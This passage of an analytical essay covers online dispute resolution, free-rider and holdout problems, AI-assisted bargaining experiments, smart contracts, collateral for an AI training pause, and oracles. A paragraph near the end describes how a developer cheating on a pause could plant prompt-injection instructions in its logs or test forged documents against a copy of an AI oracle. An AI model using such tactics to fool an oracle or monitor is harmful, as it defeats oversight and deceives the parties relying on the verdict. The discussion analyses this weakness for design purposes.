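The European Union's platform opened in February 2016 for disputes over online purchases. A consumer filled in a form, and the trader had 30 days to agree to use an approved dispute resolution body. If the trader didn't agree, the platform closed the case automatically.

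| | Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024/25 | EU platform, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 5.7 million | About 450 million |
| New cases | 8,806 | 17,012 |
| If the respondent stays silent | The tribunal can decide without them | The case closes |
| Cases that ended in a third party's decision or other outcome | 2,695 | 107 |

From 2016 to 2022, the EU's online dispute resolution platform had 20.9 million visits and received 177,127 complaints. According to the European Commission's *Application of Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution for consumer disputes* (2023), traders agreed to refer 3,608 of these (2%) to a dispute body, and 1,490 reached an outcome. Traders left 80% to 85% of complaints unanswered. The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed that July under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024).

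According to the regulation, traders agreed to refer about 200 cases each year. That matches the average number of completed outcomes in the Commission's table, but referrals never fell below 318, so the lawmakers seem to have confused the two. The Commission's figures may also miss some successes, since user surveys found that up to 40% of cases, depending on the year, were settled outside the platform. An official complaint may have prompted some of these traders to settle, though others would have done so anyway.

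The Civil Resolution Tribunal's settlement rate is also uncertain. The tribunal reports that 54% of disputes ended by consent or withdrawal, and explains that many people withdraw because they have reached an agreement. But in one month of 2026 it recorded 232 small claims as withdrawn and only 22 as resolved by agreement, and some of the people who withdrew had presumably given up.

The tribunal is not fast either. The average dispute took 277 days in 2024/25, up from 150 two years earlier, and 8,044 disputes were still open at the end of the year. The tribunal blames rising demand and a shortage of staff. When many of its staff went on strike in autumn 2025, it closed about 55% fewer disputes than usual, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025). An AI that drafted decisions, as the American Arbitration Association's tool does, might shorten the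 queue. The EU platform had a problem at an earlier stage, because most cases never reached anyone who could decide them.

### Was enforcement the reason?

The eBay, British Columbia and EU cases suggest that online dispute resolution systems generally work when the operator can enforce the result and fail when it can't, but the evidence allows other explanations.

The Commission mainly blames the growth of large marketplaces. Lawmakers proposed the platform in 2011, expecting it to help small traders sell across borders. By the time it opened, many of those traders were selling through marketplaces with their own complaint systems, so the platform presumably received many of the disputes that nobody else would handle. This explanation partly supports the lesson about enforcement, because a marketplace's complaint system works well when it controls the seller's money or account.

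Poor design probably explains some of the wasted visits. In 2022, more than 200,000 people took a self-test that told them where to take their problem, while only 17,000 filed a complaint. But design doesn't explain the traders' silence very well. They still didn't reply after the Commission rebuilt the site in 2017 and 2018, rewrote the notifications, tried to keep them out of spam folders and tested different messages on consumers.

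Low awareness also explains only part of it. In a 2019 survey, 43% of retailers had never heard of this kind of dispute resolution. Some may have mistaken the platform's emails for junk. But 19,000 companies registered on the platform, and every online trader in the EU had to link to it.

The best evidence that enforcement alone doesn't explain whether traders cooperate comes from the national dispute bodies to which the platform was supposed to send cases. They receive about 300,000 eligible disputes a year. On average, no more than 10% of traders refuse to take part, although 64% of the bodies issue only non-binding outcomes. Traders evidently cooperate even with bodies that can't force them to pay. Some of them may have no choice about taking part, since six countries require it and several others do so in certain sectors. Consumers may also tend to approach bodies that the trader has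 already joined, which would keep refusals low.

The platform's records could help settle the matter. If the lack of compulsion was the main problem, traders in Denmark and Hungary, where participation is compulsory, should have replied much more often than traders in Ireland, where it is voluntary. If bad design was the main problem, the reply rates should have been similar.

Cybersettle and Pactum suggest that a system may not need enforcement by its operator if the parties have something to lose by staying out. Neither could compel anyone to negotiate, but a city that refused to settle would face a lawsuit, and a supplier that ignored Walmart might lose a customer. A trader who ignored the EU platform usually faced no such consequence and avoided paying a refund.

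The EU platform therefore suggests that cheap procedures are not enough. It worked in many languages, and the dispute bodies behind it charged consumers little or nothing. A language model could have improved the form and written a more persuasive message to the trader, but the trader could still have ignored it.

Most of the successes also involved small sums and familiar problems. eBay could learn from millions of disputes over missing parcels, and one wrong decision cost somebody about $80. The Civil Resolution Tribunal accepts condominium disputes of any size, and 35% of those needed a final decision, compared with 23% of small claims. If two AI developers disagreed about whether one had broken a pause in training, they would have few earlier cases and perhaps billions of dollars at stake. They would also have no operator holding their money unless they had agreed on one beforehand.

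## Free riders and holdouts when negotiation is almost free

When many parties negotiate over something that would benefit them all, staying away can be even more advantageous than it was for traders on the EU's platform, because the absent party still gets the benefit. Lower negotiation costs make it easier for participants to reach a deal, but don't give the others a reason to take part.

### Ten developers and a test centre

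The Coase theorem assumes that everyone affected will bargain. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) objected that in a truly voluntary process, each person first decides alone whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain with each other.

Suppose ten AI developers would each gain 3 million dollars from a centre that tests models for dangerous flaws. The centre costs 13 million and publishes everything it learns, so a developer that pays nothing gains as much as one that pays. Together they would gain 30 million, a surplus of 17 million over the cost. Each developer decides whether to join without knowing what the others will do, and those that join build the centre and split the cost equally if their combined gain exceeds it. At least five have to join, because four would gain only 12 million between them, while five would gain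 15 million.

If all ten developers join, each pays 1.3 million and has a net gain of 1.7 million. But a developer that stays out while the other nine build gains 3 million, so an agreement among all ten isn't stable.

Since the developers are identical, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which each joins with the same probability *p*. Joining must then be exactly as good as staying out. It helps a developer only when exactly four of the other nine have joined, because she then completes the group and gains 3 − 13/5 = 0.4. If five or more others have joined, she only adds herself to the bill. With *P*(*k*) as the chance that exactly *k* of the other nine join, the condition is

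0.4·*P*(4) = (13/6)·*P*(5) + (13/7)·*P*(6) + (13/8)·*P*(7) + (13/9)·*P*(8) + (13/10)·*P*(9)

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.14. The chance that at least five of the ten join is then about 0.8%, and each developer's expected gain is about $14,000 instead of $1.7 million. This calculation includes no negotiating costs, so the developers would almost never build the centre even if AI delegates could draft the contract in a second.

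In the better equilibria, exactly five developers join. Each of the five gains 0.4 million and would lose that by leaving, since the project would collapse. Each outsider gains 3 million and would be worse off as a sixth member. The centre gets built and the developers together gain the full surplus of 17 million, so the result is efficient, though hardly fair. But 252 different groups of five could do this, and every developer would rather be outside the group.

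An AI mediator could help with that choice. Krier suggests that agents could condition their actions on shared signals, and here the mediator could draw five names by lot. If everyone expects the others to follow the draw, nobody gains by ignoring it, and each developer's expected gain before the draw is 1.7 million. Any other random method would work as well as an AI, though, and the arrangement could easily fail. A chosen developer that values the centre at 2.5 million instead of 3 million would refuse to pay 2.6 million. Another developer might announce before the draw that it will never pay, hoping that the mediator leaves its name out.

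Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but by somewhat less than the theory predicts.

### Talks that continue until everyone joins

The developers in this example have only one chance to join, whereas *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) models players who have many. In the paper's example, three players each have 1 to keep or contribute, and every unit contributed gives each player 0.6. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.8. If only two contribute, they end with 1.2 each and the player who stayed out ends with 2.2.

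The other two don't have to settle without him. They can refuse to sign anything, start again and expect 1.8 each once he joins. If he foresees this, he has no reason to stay away. Okada proves that if the chance of talks ending between rounds is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. Okada sets aside another equilibrium in which nobody ever joins.

The larger the group, the smaller the risk of the talks collapsing must be for waiting to pay. Suppose nine of the ten developers have joined. They can build now and gain 1.56 million each, or wait for the tenth and gain 1.7 million each if the talks succeed. Waiting pays only if the risk of collapse is below about 8.5%. With a hundred developers and the same cost per head, that threshold falls to about 0.8%. Dixit and Olson also concluded that even very small transaction costs could destroy the efficient equilibrium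 in their model.

AI agents could reduce the risk that talks break down between rounds, because they can hold another round in a minute. But talks also end because a government changes or a firm decides to release its model, and faster drafting doesn't prevent either.

Free riding can occur even when the owners of a good can exclude people who don't pay. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Splitting the cost of the good cable equally would leave each family 8 ahead.

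Now suppose family A refuses to contribute and waits to buy access later, at a price that splits its benefit equally with family B. If B buys the good cable, it pays 32, gets 24 from using it and 12 from A, and ends 4 ahead. With the poor cable it ends 5 ahead, so it buys that one. A ends 10 ahead, more than the 8 it would have gained by contributing to the good cable, but the families' combined gain is 15 instead of 16.

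This result depends on A being unable to make its own offer while it stays out, an assumption that Ellingsen and Paltseva call debatable. In their later model, by contrast, presented in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two parties who can contract freely reach an efficient outcome whether or not they are obliged to negotiate. With three or more parties, voluntary participation can still make every equilibrium inefficient, usually because the group provides too little of a public good.

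Compulsory attendance is one answer, and changing who owns what is another. If ten fishermen each have the right to fish as much as they like, one of them can ignore an agreement on quotas and profit from the others' restraint. If they own the fishing ground jointly, he needs the group's permission to fish at all, and he can't get it by staying out of the negotiations. AI could administer such an arrangement cheaply, but somebody would first have to persuade or compel the fishermen to give up their separate rights.

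### Treaties that stay small or shallow

Governments usually can't force each other to join negotiations or stay in an agreement. The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) showed why treaties that countries are free to leave tend to have few members or require little of them.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of emissions cut by any country is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a treaty of *k* countries, each member counts the benefit to all *k* members, so it cuts *k* units.

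| Treaty members | Cut by each member | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

A country that leaves the treaty of ten cuts only 1 unit but still benefits from the 9 units that each of the remaining nine cuts, so it gains 81.5 instead of 50. The same incentive breaks up every treaty with more than three members. A treaty of three just survives, because a member gains 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, but that treaty achieves only 12% of the possible improvement.

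A less demanding treaty can keep all ten countries. Suppose each agrees to cut 2 units and gains 18. If one left, the others would cut only 1.8 units each. A country that left would gain only 16.7, so all ten stay. The total gain is 180, which is better than the small treaty's 143 but far below 500. AI delegates could find such compromises quickly, but they wouldn't close the gap between 180 and 500, because it comes from the countries' incentives.

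In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed changing those incentives with a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stay out. In his simulations, only coalitions with minimal emissions cuts were stable without penalties, but small tariffs could hold together a large coalition with substantial cuts. In the ten-country example, the penalty would have to exceed 31.5 to keep everyone in the full treaty.

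AI developers could similarly deny outsiders access to shared safety research or computing contracts. A loss of more than 1.3 million would deter any developer from leaving the test centre once all ten had joined, but the loss would have to exceed 2.17 million to bring in a sixth when only five had joined. Climate clubs involve coercion because they penalise outsiders who never agreed to the terms, and a cartel could use the same method.

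### Thresholds and refund bonuses

The ten developers could do without penalties by writing a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. Nobody could then free ride, because a developer that refuses gets nothing, while one that signs gains 1.7 million if the others sign too.

However, if nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would rather cancel the contract and build the centre anyway for 1.56 million each. The tenth developer may count on this. The threshold works only if the nine can commit not to write a new contract. The threshold also gives every developer a veto, so the last to sign can demand that the others pay its share.

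A threshold of five would weaken the veto but leave five developers paying for the rest. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) examined groups that vote on how many members must join before an agreement takes effect. In theory, players who care only about their own payoffs choose an efficient threshold, and enough of them join to meet it. Players who dislike inequality may insist on a larger group than efficiency requires or block the agreement, and behaviour in the experiments was consistent with this. People might therefore resist an AI mediator's recommendation of the efficient group size even if they understood it.

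Another solution is to promise everyone who signs a refund and a bonus if too few people sign, as Tabarrok (1998) proposes in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. Suppose an entrepreneur asks each developer for 1.5 million and will build the centre only if all ten accept. If any refuse, those who accepted get their money back plus 0.1 million.

A developer who accepts gains 1.5 million if the other nine also accept and 0.1 million if at least one of them refuses. Refusing gains it nothing in either case. Accepting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the others do. All ten accept, so the entrepreneur collects 15 million, spends 13 million and keeps 2 million, without having to pay the bonus.

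The contract needs no coercion beyond enforcing promises people chose to make. But the entrepreneur has to know what the centre is worth to each developer. If each has a 5% chance of valuing it at only 1 million, and therefore refusing to pay 1.5 million, all ten would accept about 60% of the time. With a hundred developers, the chance falls to about 0.6%, and the entrepreneur would usually owe bonuses to nearly all of them. She could require fewer signatures, but then some developers could again hope to benefit without signing. AI could help her estimate the values before making the offer, which may be worth more to her than cheap contracts.

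### Holdouts and land assembly

A free rider hopes the deal will go ahead without her, while a holdout knows the deal needs her consent and charges for it. The usual example of a holdout is someone who owns one of several adjoining plots of land that a developer needs.

*Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (Miceli 2009) models two owners whose plots are worth more together than apart. Suppose each plot is worth £300,000 alone, the pair is worth £800,000, and a delay would cost £50,000. Miceli assumes for simplicity that the owners receive the whole gain. The first to sell gets only the £300,000 that a single plot is worth, while the second can also demand the £200,000 that combining the plots adds.

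| | Owner B sells now | Owner B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner A sells now** | A gets £400,000, B gets £400,000 | A gets £300,000, B gets £500,000 |
| **Owner A waits** | A gets £500,000, B gets £300,000 | A gets £375,000, B gets £375,000 |

Each owner does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so they both wait and waste £50,000. Easy contracting could solve this version of the problem. Each owner's delegate could agree to sell for £400,000 on condition that the other did the same, and neither would have to go first. But either owner could still insist on £450,000, and with twenty plots, any of twenty owners could. Today developers often buy through agents who conceal the project, so that no owner knows how much her plot matters. Open bargaining between everyone's delegates would make the project harder to conceal.

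Miceli's main point is that governments need different powers for the two problems. Free riders buy too little of a public good, so the government taxes them and buys it on their behalf. Holdouts sell too little land, so the government can force a sale at market value, a power called eminent domain in the US. A new motorway may need both powers. A police force needs only taxes, because it can buy its patrol cars from willing sellers.

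Courts also sometimes replace a veto with a price. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.*, people living near a factory asked the court to shut it down. The court let the factory keep operating and awarded them damages, so the factory didn't have to buy each resident's consent.

A serious problem with forced sales is that a buyer who pays only market value may take land that is worth more to the people living on it. Miceli notes that market value is generally less than an owner's reservation value, the lowest price the owner would willingly accept. Detroit once took an entire neighbourhood for a General Motors plant. Michigan's supreme court approved the taking, then rejected its own reasoning in a different case in 2004.

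### Krier's bargaining club

Krier wants to overcome holdouts without forced sales. The homeowners in his example would join a voluntary bargaining club and privately tell its software the least they would accept. The software would combine these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer, and every owner would receive the same "common clearing price". Krier argues that each member does best by reporting her minimum honestly, since exaggerating it could prevent the deal and wouldn't increase her own payment.

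In the earlier example of the fifty homeowners, the building is worth £800,000 to its developer, or £16,000 per home. If the owners' losses instead range evenly from almost nothing to £20,000, they total about £500,000, so the building should go ahead. But a single price that every owner accepts must be about £20,000, because one owner would lose nearly that much. Fifty such payments come to about £1 million, so the developer leaves and the club fails even if every member is honest.

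Reporting a loss honestly isn't always an owner's best strategy either. Suppose the largest loss is only £12,000. An owner who claims £15,000 raises the common price to £15,000 and gets £3,000 more than if everyone had been honest. She risks losing the deal, which collapses if the price goes above £16,000, but her agent may have a good estimate of what the developer can pay.

Krier's claim holds if the members' figures can't affect the price. The developer could offer each owner £16,000 and ask for a yes or a no, so that no owner would gain by lying. But one owner with a loss of £17,000 could still stop the project. The club could instead pay owners different amounts according to their stated losses. That would cost much less if the owners were honest, but they would all have a reason to exaggerate.

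A cleverer rule would not solve the problem for a large group. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied decisions that need everyone's agreement when each person privately knows what the decision is worth to her. If those values are independent, the probability that the group makes an efficient change goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows from the start that the change is efficient.

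The homeowner example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each owner's loss is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to £20,000, independently of the others', and the developer can pay £16,000 per home. The table shows how often the building is worth more than the owners' combined losses, and how often the best voluntary rule would let it go ahead.

| Number of owners | Building is worthwhile | Best voluntary rule allows it |
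|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 92% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 2% |

With fifty owners, one person's claim hardly affects whether the deal goes through, so she can claim close to £20,000 at little risk. To keep her honest, the rule has to pay her nearly as much as she would have earned by exaggerating. For a large group, the payments needed approach £20,000 per home, which is £4,000 more per home than the developer has. Better reasoning by the AI doesn't change this result, just as it doesn't change the two-party limit on mediators.

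Better evidence about the owners' losses might help. If the software could show from past house sales that no owner would lose more than £15,000, the developer could pay everyone that amount and build. It would also help if the owners' losses were related, as it does with two parties. But sales records don't show how much a particular resident dislikes the view.

The club could also replace unanimity with a two-thirds vote. If each owner were paid £15,000, about three quarters would gain, so the vote would approve the building for a total of £750,000. An owner who stood to lose £20,000 from it would be £5,000 worse off. If she heard about the project before joining the club, she would stay out and keep her veto. The vote could bind her only if the voting rule was in the deeds when she bought her house, or if the law imposed it.

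Krier's instant coalition of ten thousand residents against a factory is plausible when the residents hold the right to clean air, because the factory needs to pay only those who take part. If the factory has the right to pollute, residents can again free ride on those who join the coalition.

### A tax on the price each owner claims

Krier suggests discouraging owners from demanding absurd prices with a tax in the style of the economist Arnold Harberger. Each owner would regularly pay a percentage of the price she claimed, so someone who valued her property at $10 million to block a development would pay tax on $10 million.

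The tax would discourage a claim like that, but it makes an honest claim the owner's best choice only at one particular rate. Suppose the building would cost an owner £10,000, and each year there is a 3% chance of a developer willing to pay her that much. Raising her claim by £100 would gain her an extra £3 a year on average from a possible sale. Losing a sale at about £10,000 would cost her almost nothing, because the payment would only offset her loss from the building.

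With a tax of 1%, the higher claim costs her £1 a year, so she exaggerates. With a tax of 5%, she saves £5 a year for each £100 she takes off her claim and gives up only £3, so she understates her loss and may have to accept the building for less than the full amount. Only a 3% tax gives her no reason to do either. The right rate differs between owners and changes with the property market. A capable AI delegate would notice when the rate was wrong and adjust its principal's claim.

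The tax is also harder on people with little cash. A pensioner who would need £20,000 to accept the building might claim only £5,000 because she can't afford the annual bill.

A voluntary club also can't tax a holdout who refuses to join. A government could impose the tax, or an association could if its members had accepted that power when they bought their homes. This is consistent with Krier's scheme, which keeps the state as enforcer, but it means his answer to holdouts relies on compulsion, much as forced sales do. Its advantage over forced sales is that owners have some say over the price.

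### Vetoes between language models

Even with everyone at the table and all the payoffs public, agents can miss a deal that would help them all. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one language model represent three groups, each with instructions to get the most for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. A single no left every group with its fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

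| Plan | Group making the offer | Group making the request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting group voted no to avoid losing 9 points. The vote record alone would make it look like a holdout, even though it had asked for a plan that benefited everyone. The proposer ended up with 41 points instead of the 57 it could have had from the other compromise.

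Ali's final experiment included 60 games with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. In every game, the group at risk of a loss asked for a plan that was good for all three groups. Proposers ignored most of these requests, and only 6 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone. When Ali showed a second copy of the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 of the 60 games ended in such an agreement. Both copies were reminded that the offer needed three votes. Across both sets of games, voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and vetoed all 83 that would have hurt the requesting group.

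The improvement is large, but the proposers started very low. Two of the four plans in each game were good for everyone, so choosing at random would have put one of them to the vote half the time, and the proposers with counts did so 52% of the time. Always offering the requested plan would have worked in all 60 games. The proposers may also have picked any plan marked with a three without working out how the others would vote.

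Dropping the veto wasn't a good alternative. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers where the groups' interests conflicted passed under majority rule, and each of those 15 harmed a group. Only two passed under unanimity, and both were good for everyone.

Ali tested the counts on one model, under unanimity, with one offer per game. A proposer couldn't improve its offer after a veto, and a voter couldn't refuse a good plan in hope of a better one, so there was little room for a true holdout. The software also had access to every payoff. A real mediator would have to learn from fifty homeowners which of them would gain, and they would have reasons to mislead it.

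Within those limits, the result suggests that software could provide an easy safeguard by showing negotiators who gains from each proposal and putting any plan that helps everyone to a vote. But none of Ali's groups could refuse to take part and still enjoy the benefits. An experiment on free riding would have to give each agent that option before the bargaining began.

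## What smart contracts and collateral can enforce

Even when every party that matters has signed an agreement, each may gain by breaking it. Courts are slow and expensive, so Krier and ARIA hope software can do part of the courts' work by holding money and paying it out when the parties do what they agreed to do.

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Nick Szabo, whose *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (1997) proposed writing the terms of a contract into software and hardware to make the contract hard to break. An extract in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* gives the example of a car bought on credit. The car's security system includes a back door for the lender, which the buyer's final payment switches off permanently. If the driver were leasing the car, the final payment would end her access instead. The lender can enforce the contract without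 a judge because the software controls the car.

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds assets and transfers them when coded conditions are met. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that none of them can alter it alone. Suppose an importer orders $10,000 of coffee, which has to reach Rotterdam by 1 March. The contract would work as follows:

1. **Deposit.** The importer sends $10,000 in digital currency to the program, and can no longer take it back on her own.
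2. **Condition.** The program contains the rule that both sides accepted. It pays the exporter if the coffee arrives by 1 March and otherwise refunds the importer.
3. **Oracle report.** The program has no access to the port, so it needs an oracle, which is whatever source tells a smart contract what happened in the world outside the program. Here the port's cargo system sends a signed message.
4. **Release.** The program transfers the money according to the rule, without asking either side.

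The exporter no longer has to worry that the importer won't pay, and the importer can't lose her money to an exporter who ships nothing. But the program can only move what it holds, so while it can refund the importer, it can't make the exporter ship the coffee.

### Atomic swaps

The parties don't need an oracle if everything they promise to do takes place on a blockchain. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) imagines that Alice wants to trade her guilders for Bob's florins, two digital currencies on separate blockchains. They don't trust each other, so neither wants to pay first. An atomic swap ensures that either both payments happen or neither does. It relies on a hash function, which turns a secret into a code from which nobody can realistically recover the secret. With deadlines of one and two days, it works like this:

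1. Alice chooses a secret and computes its code. She locks her guilders in a program that pays Bob if he supplies the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise refunds her.
2. Bob sees that the guilders are there. He locks his florins in a second program with the same code, which pays Alice if she supplies the secret within 24 hours, and otherwise refunds him.
3. Alice supplies the secret and collects the florins, which makes the secret public.
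4. Bob reads the secret and uses it to collect the guilders.

Bob gets the later deadline because Alice might wait until the last minute to reveal the secret. The method also works for longer chains of transfers. In an example from *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps with Improved Space and Local Time Complexity* (2019), Alice gives Bob music copyrights, Bob gives Carol a digital currency, and Carol gives Alice bitcoins. The deadlines for these transfers are six, five and four periods away, respectively.

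*Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025) reports that a user called TierNolan proposed atomic swaps on an internet forum in 2013 and that people now use them. Herlihy's *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (2018) presents a general version in which nobody who follows the procedure ends up worse off, whatever the others do, and no group has an incentive to deviate.

That last guarantee assumes that everyone still wants the trade. Alice has up to a day to watch prices before she reveals the secret. If florins fall by 10%, she can let the deadline pass and take her guilders back, and Bob will have locked up his florins for nothing. She could put down a small deposit that goes to Bob if she backs out.

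In agreements about clean air or a pause in AI training, software can only hold money that a party loses if it breaks the agreement, because a program can't hold what was promised.

### How much collateral is enough

Collateral is what a party deposits in advance and forfeits if it breaks the agreement. In the earlier example of the two firms, a deposit of 4 million was enough to prevent a gain of 3 million because a cut in safety spending never went unnoticed. If *q* is the probability of detection, *C* the collateral and *G* the gain from cheating, a party that cares only about its average profit will comply when

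*q* × *C* ≥ *G*

Suppose an AI developer could gain $2 billion by secretly training a model during an agreed pause, and inspectors would have a 50% chance of catching it. To deter cheating, the deposit it forfeits if caught must be at least $4 billion. With a $3 billion deposit, the developer would lose $1.5 billion on average by cheating, which is less than the $2 billion it would gain.

The developer gets the deposit back if it complies, but in the meantime it can't spend the money on chips or staff. If it could earn 10% a year by investing the money in its business, and the deposit earns 4%, a six-month pause costs it 3% of the deposit.

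| Chance of detection | Deposit needed | Cost of tying it up for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.2 billion | $67 million |
| 80% | $2.5 billion | $75 million |
| 50% | $4 billion | $120 million |
| 10% | $20 billion | $600 million |

Better monitoring therefore reduces how much money a developer has to lock up. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 80% would save each developer $45 million over six months, which it could spend on inspections. AI tools that search a developer's records for signs of cheating might pay for themselves this way.

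False accusations can cost an honest developer more than tying up capital in a deposit does. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer 5% of the time, honesty becomes less attractive, and the deposit has to rise to $2 billion divided by 0.45, or about $4.4 billion. An honest developer then loses an average of $222 million to false accusations.

Some parties could gain more by cheating than they could deposit. If a developer expected to make $300 billion by winning a race, and the chance of detection was 50%, it would have to deposit $600 billion to offset the expected gain from cheating. A start-up with $100 million might have nearly as much to gain, but could deposit far less.

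Splitting a deal into stages sometimes solves this. If a supplier delivers a $12 million order in twelve equal monthly parts and the customer pays for each as it arrives, neither can cheat the other out of more than $1 million. Parties that expect to keep dealing with each other can also rely on reputation in place of some collateral. Neither method does much to deter a developer that could win the whole market with one secret training run.

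### The oracle problem

A smart contract is only as reliable as its oracle. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, explains that cryptography can prove that nobody altered a message on its way to the program, but not that the message was true. The port's signature shows that the report came from the port, but the report could still be wrong about whether the containers held coffee.

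Large deposits make this problem worse. A developer that has cheated would pay almost $4 billion for a false report that saved its deposit. A rival that stood to receive the forfeited money would have a similar reason to fake evidence of cheating. The contract could send the money to charity instead, but then an honest developer would get no compensation when its rival cheated.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting an oracle with its own collateral. The people who vote on what happened would put up a stake, and anyone trying to control the vote would have to risk at least as much as they could gain from a false result. Under that rule, the developer's $4 billion deposit could require another $4 billion in collateral behind the oracle.

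AI could help by reading evidence that a simple data feed can't handle. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs. Three language models received the same search results and judged whether the event had happened. Combining their votes gave the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "no". The combined vote was only one percentage point better than the best single model, because the three often made the same mistakes.

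Letting the models debate reduced their accuracy to about 76%, because some dropped correct answers after debating confident models. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 98% of those. That leaves about 70% accuracy on the other questions, which Kota would send to people. One of the models was the small GPT-5 Nano, so stronger models would probably do better.

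Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on a harder set of 259 questions from another prediction market, Polymarket, where traders had disputed the answer. The best model agreed with the official ruling 89.6% of the time. Some of the rulings may have been wrong, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. Wen and colleagues only told the models to ignore information published after the ruling, so a model with web access might still have seen some.

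Neither study tested what happens when someone tries to deceive the AI. A developer that cheated on a pause would control most of the evidence, including its computing logs and staff messages. It could hide instructions to the AI in these files, similar to the winning prompt injection in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation contest. If it knew which model the oracle used, it could also test forged documents on its own copy of the model until one passed. The oracle's operator could keep the model secret, but then both developers would have to trust the operator.

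An AI oracle would be harder to fool if it could compare the developer's files with records from the developer's electricity supplier, chip vendor and data centre landlord, because the developer would then have to corrupt those companies too. Forgery would rarely be worth the trouble for small claims, such as those over delayed flights, where many independent sources report the same fact.

### Juries of token holders

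Some blockchain projects leave disputes to groups of anonymous people. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that paying them a flat fee doesn't work, because they could take the money and vote at random.

Kleros, a system for settling disputes over smart contracts, pays jurors for agreeing with each other. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, explains that jurors put up Kleros's own digital tokens as a stake, and the program draws a panel at random, favoring those with larger stakes. The jurors cast sealed votes and then reveal them. The most popular answer wins, and jurors who chose another answer lose their stakes to those who chose the winning answer. The losing party can appeal to a panel of twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of three becomes seven, then fifteen, which quickly makes bribery expensive.

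The hope is that jurors who can't consult each other will all choose the truth because it is the most obvious answer. But a juror who expects the others to make a mistake earns more by making the same one. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) compared the jurors to people who want to match each other's choice and so pick the one black square on a board. It also noted that nobody had measured how often Kleros gets the answer wrong.

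On UMA, which Polymarket uses, anyone can propose an answer by putting up a bond, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it. A challenge can lead to a vote by UMA token holders rather than by a jury drawn by lot. Those with more tokens have more votes, and UMA penalises those who vote with the minority.

In March 2025, this process produced a plainly wrong answer. Polymarket users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had not officially agreed to a deal. Somebody had proposed "yes" with a $750 bond, others had challenged it, and the vote upheld it. A trader who had bought $9,000 worth of "yes" at 9 cents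 would have collected $100,000. Polymarket admitted that the decision came too soon but refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure".

The answer was clearly wrong, but it is much less clear that anyone planned it. Many users suspected a large token holder, and *Accord* states outright that one actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the result. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports that UMA's foundation has since said it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

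A quarter of the votes may have been enough to decide the matter. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets on blockchains, explains that voters may be afraid to vote for the true answer if they see large holders backing a wrong one. UMA penalises voters in the minority, so small holders do better by following the large ones. The survey found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision.

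Voters can also bet on the questions they decide. A Wall Street Journal analysis in the Mint article linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. One such voter argued that people without a bet spend "five minutes max" on their research. A bet may encourage voters to study the question, but it also gives them a reason to vote for a false answer. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

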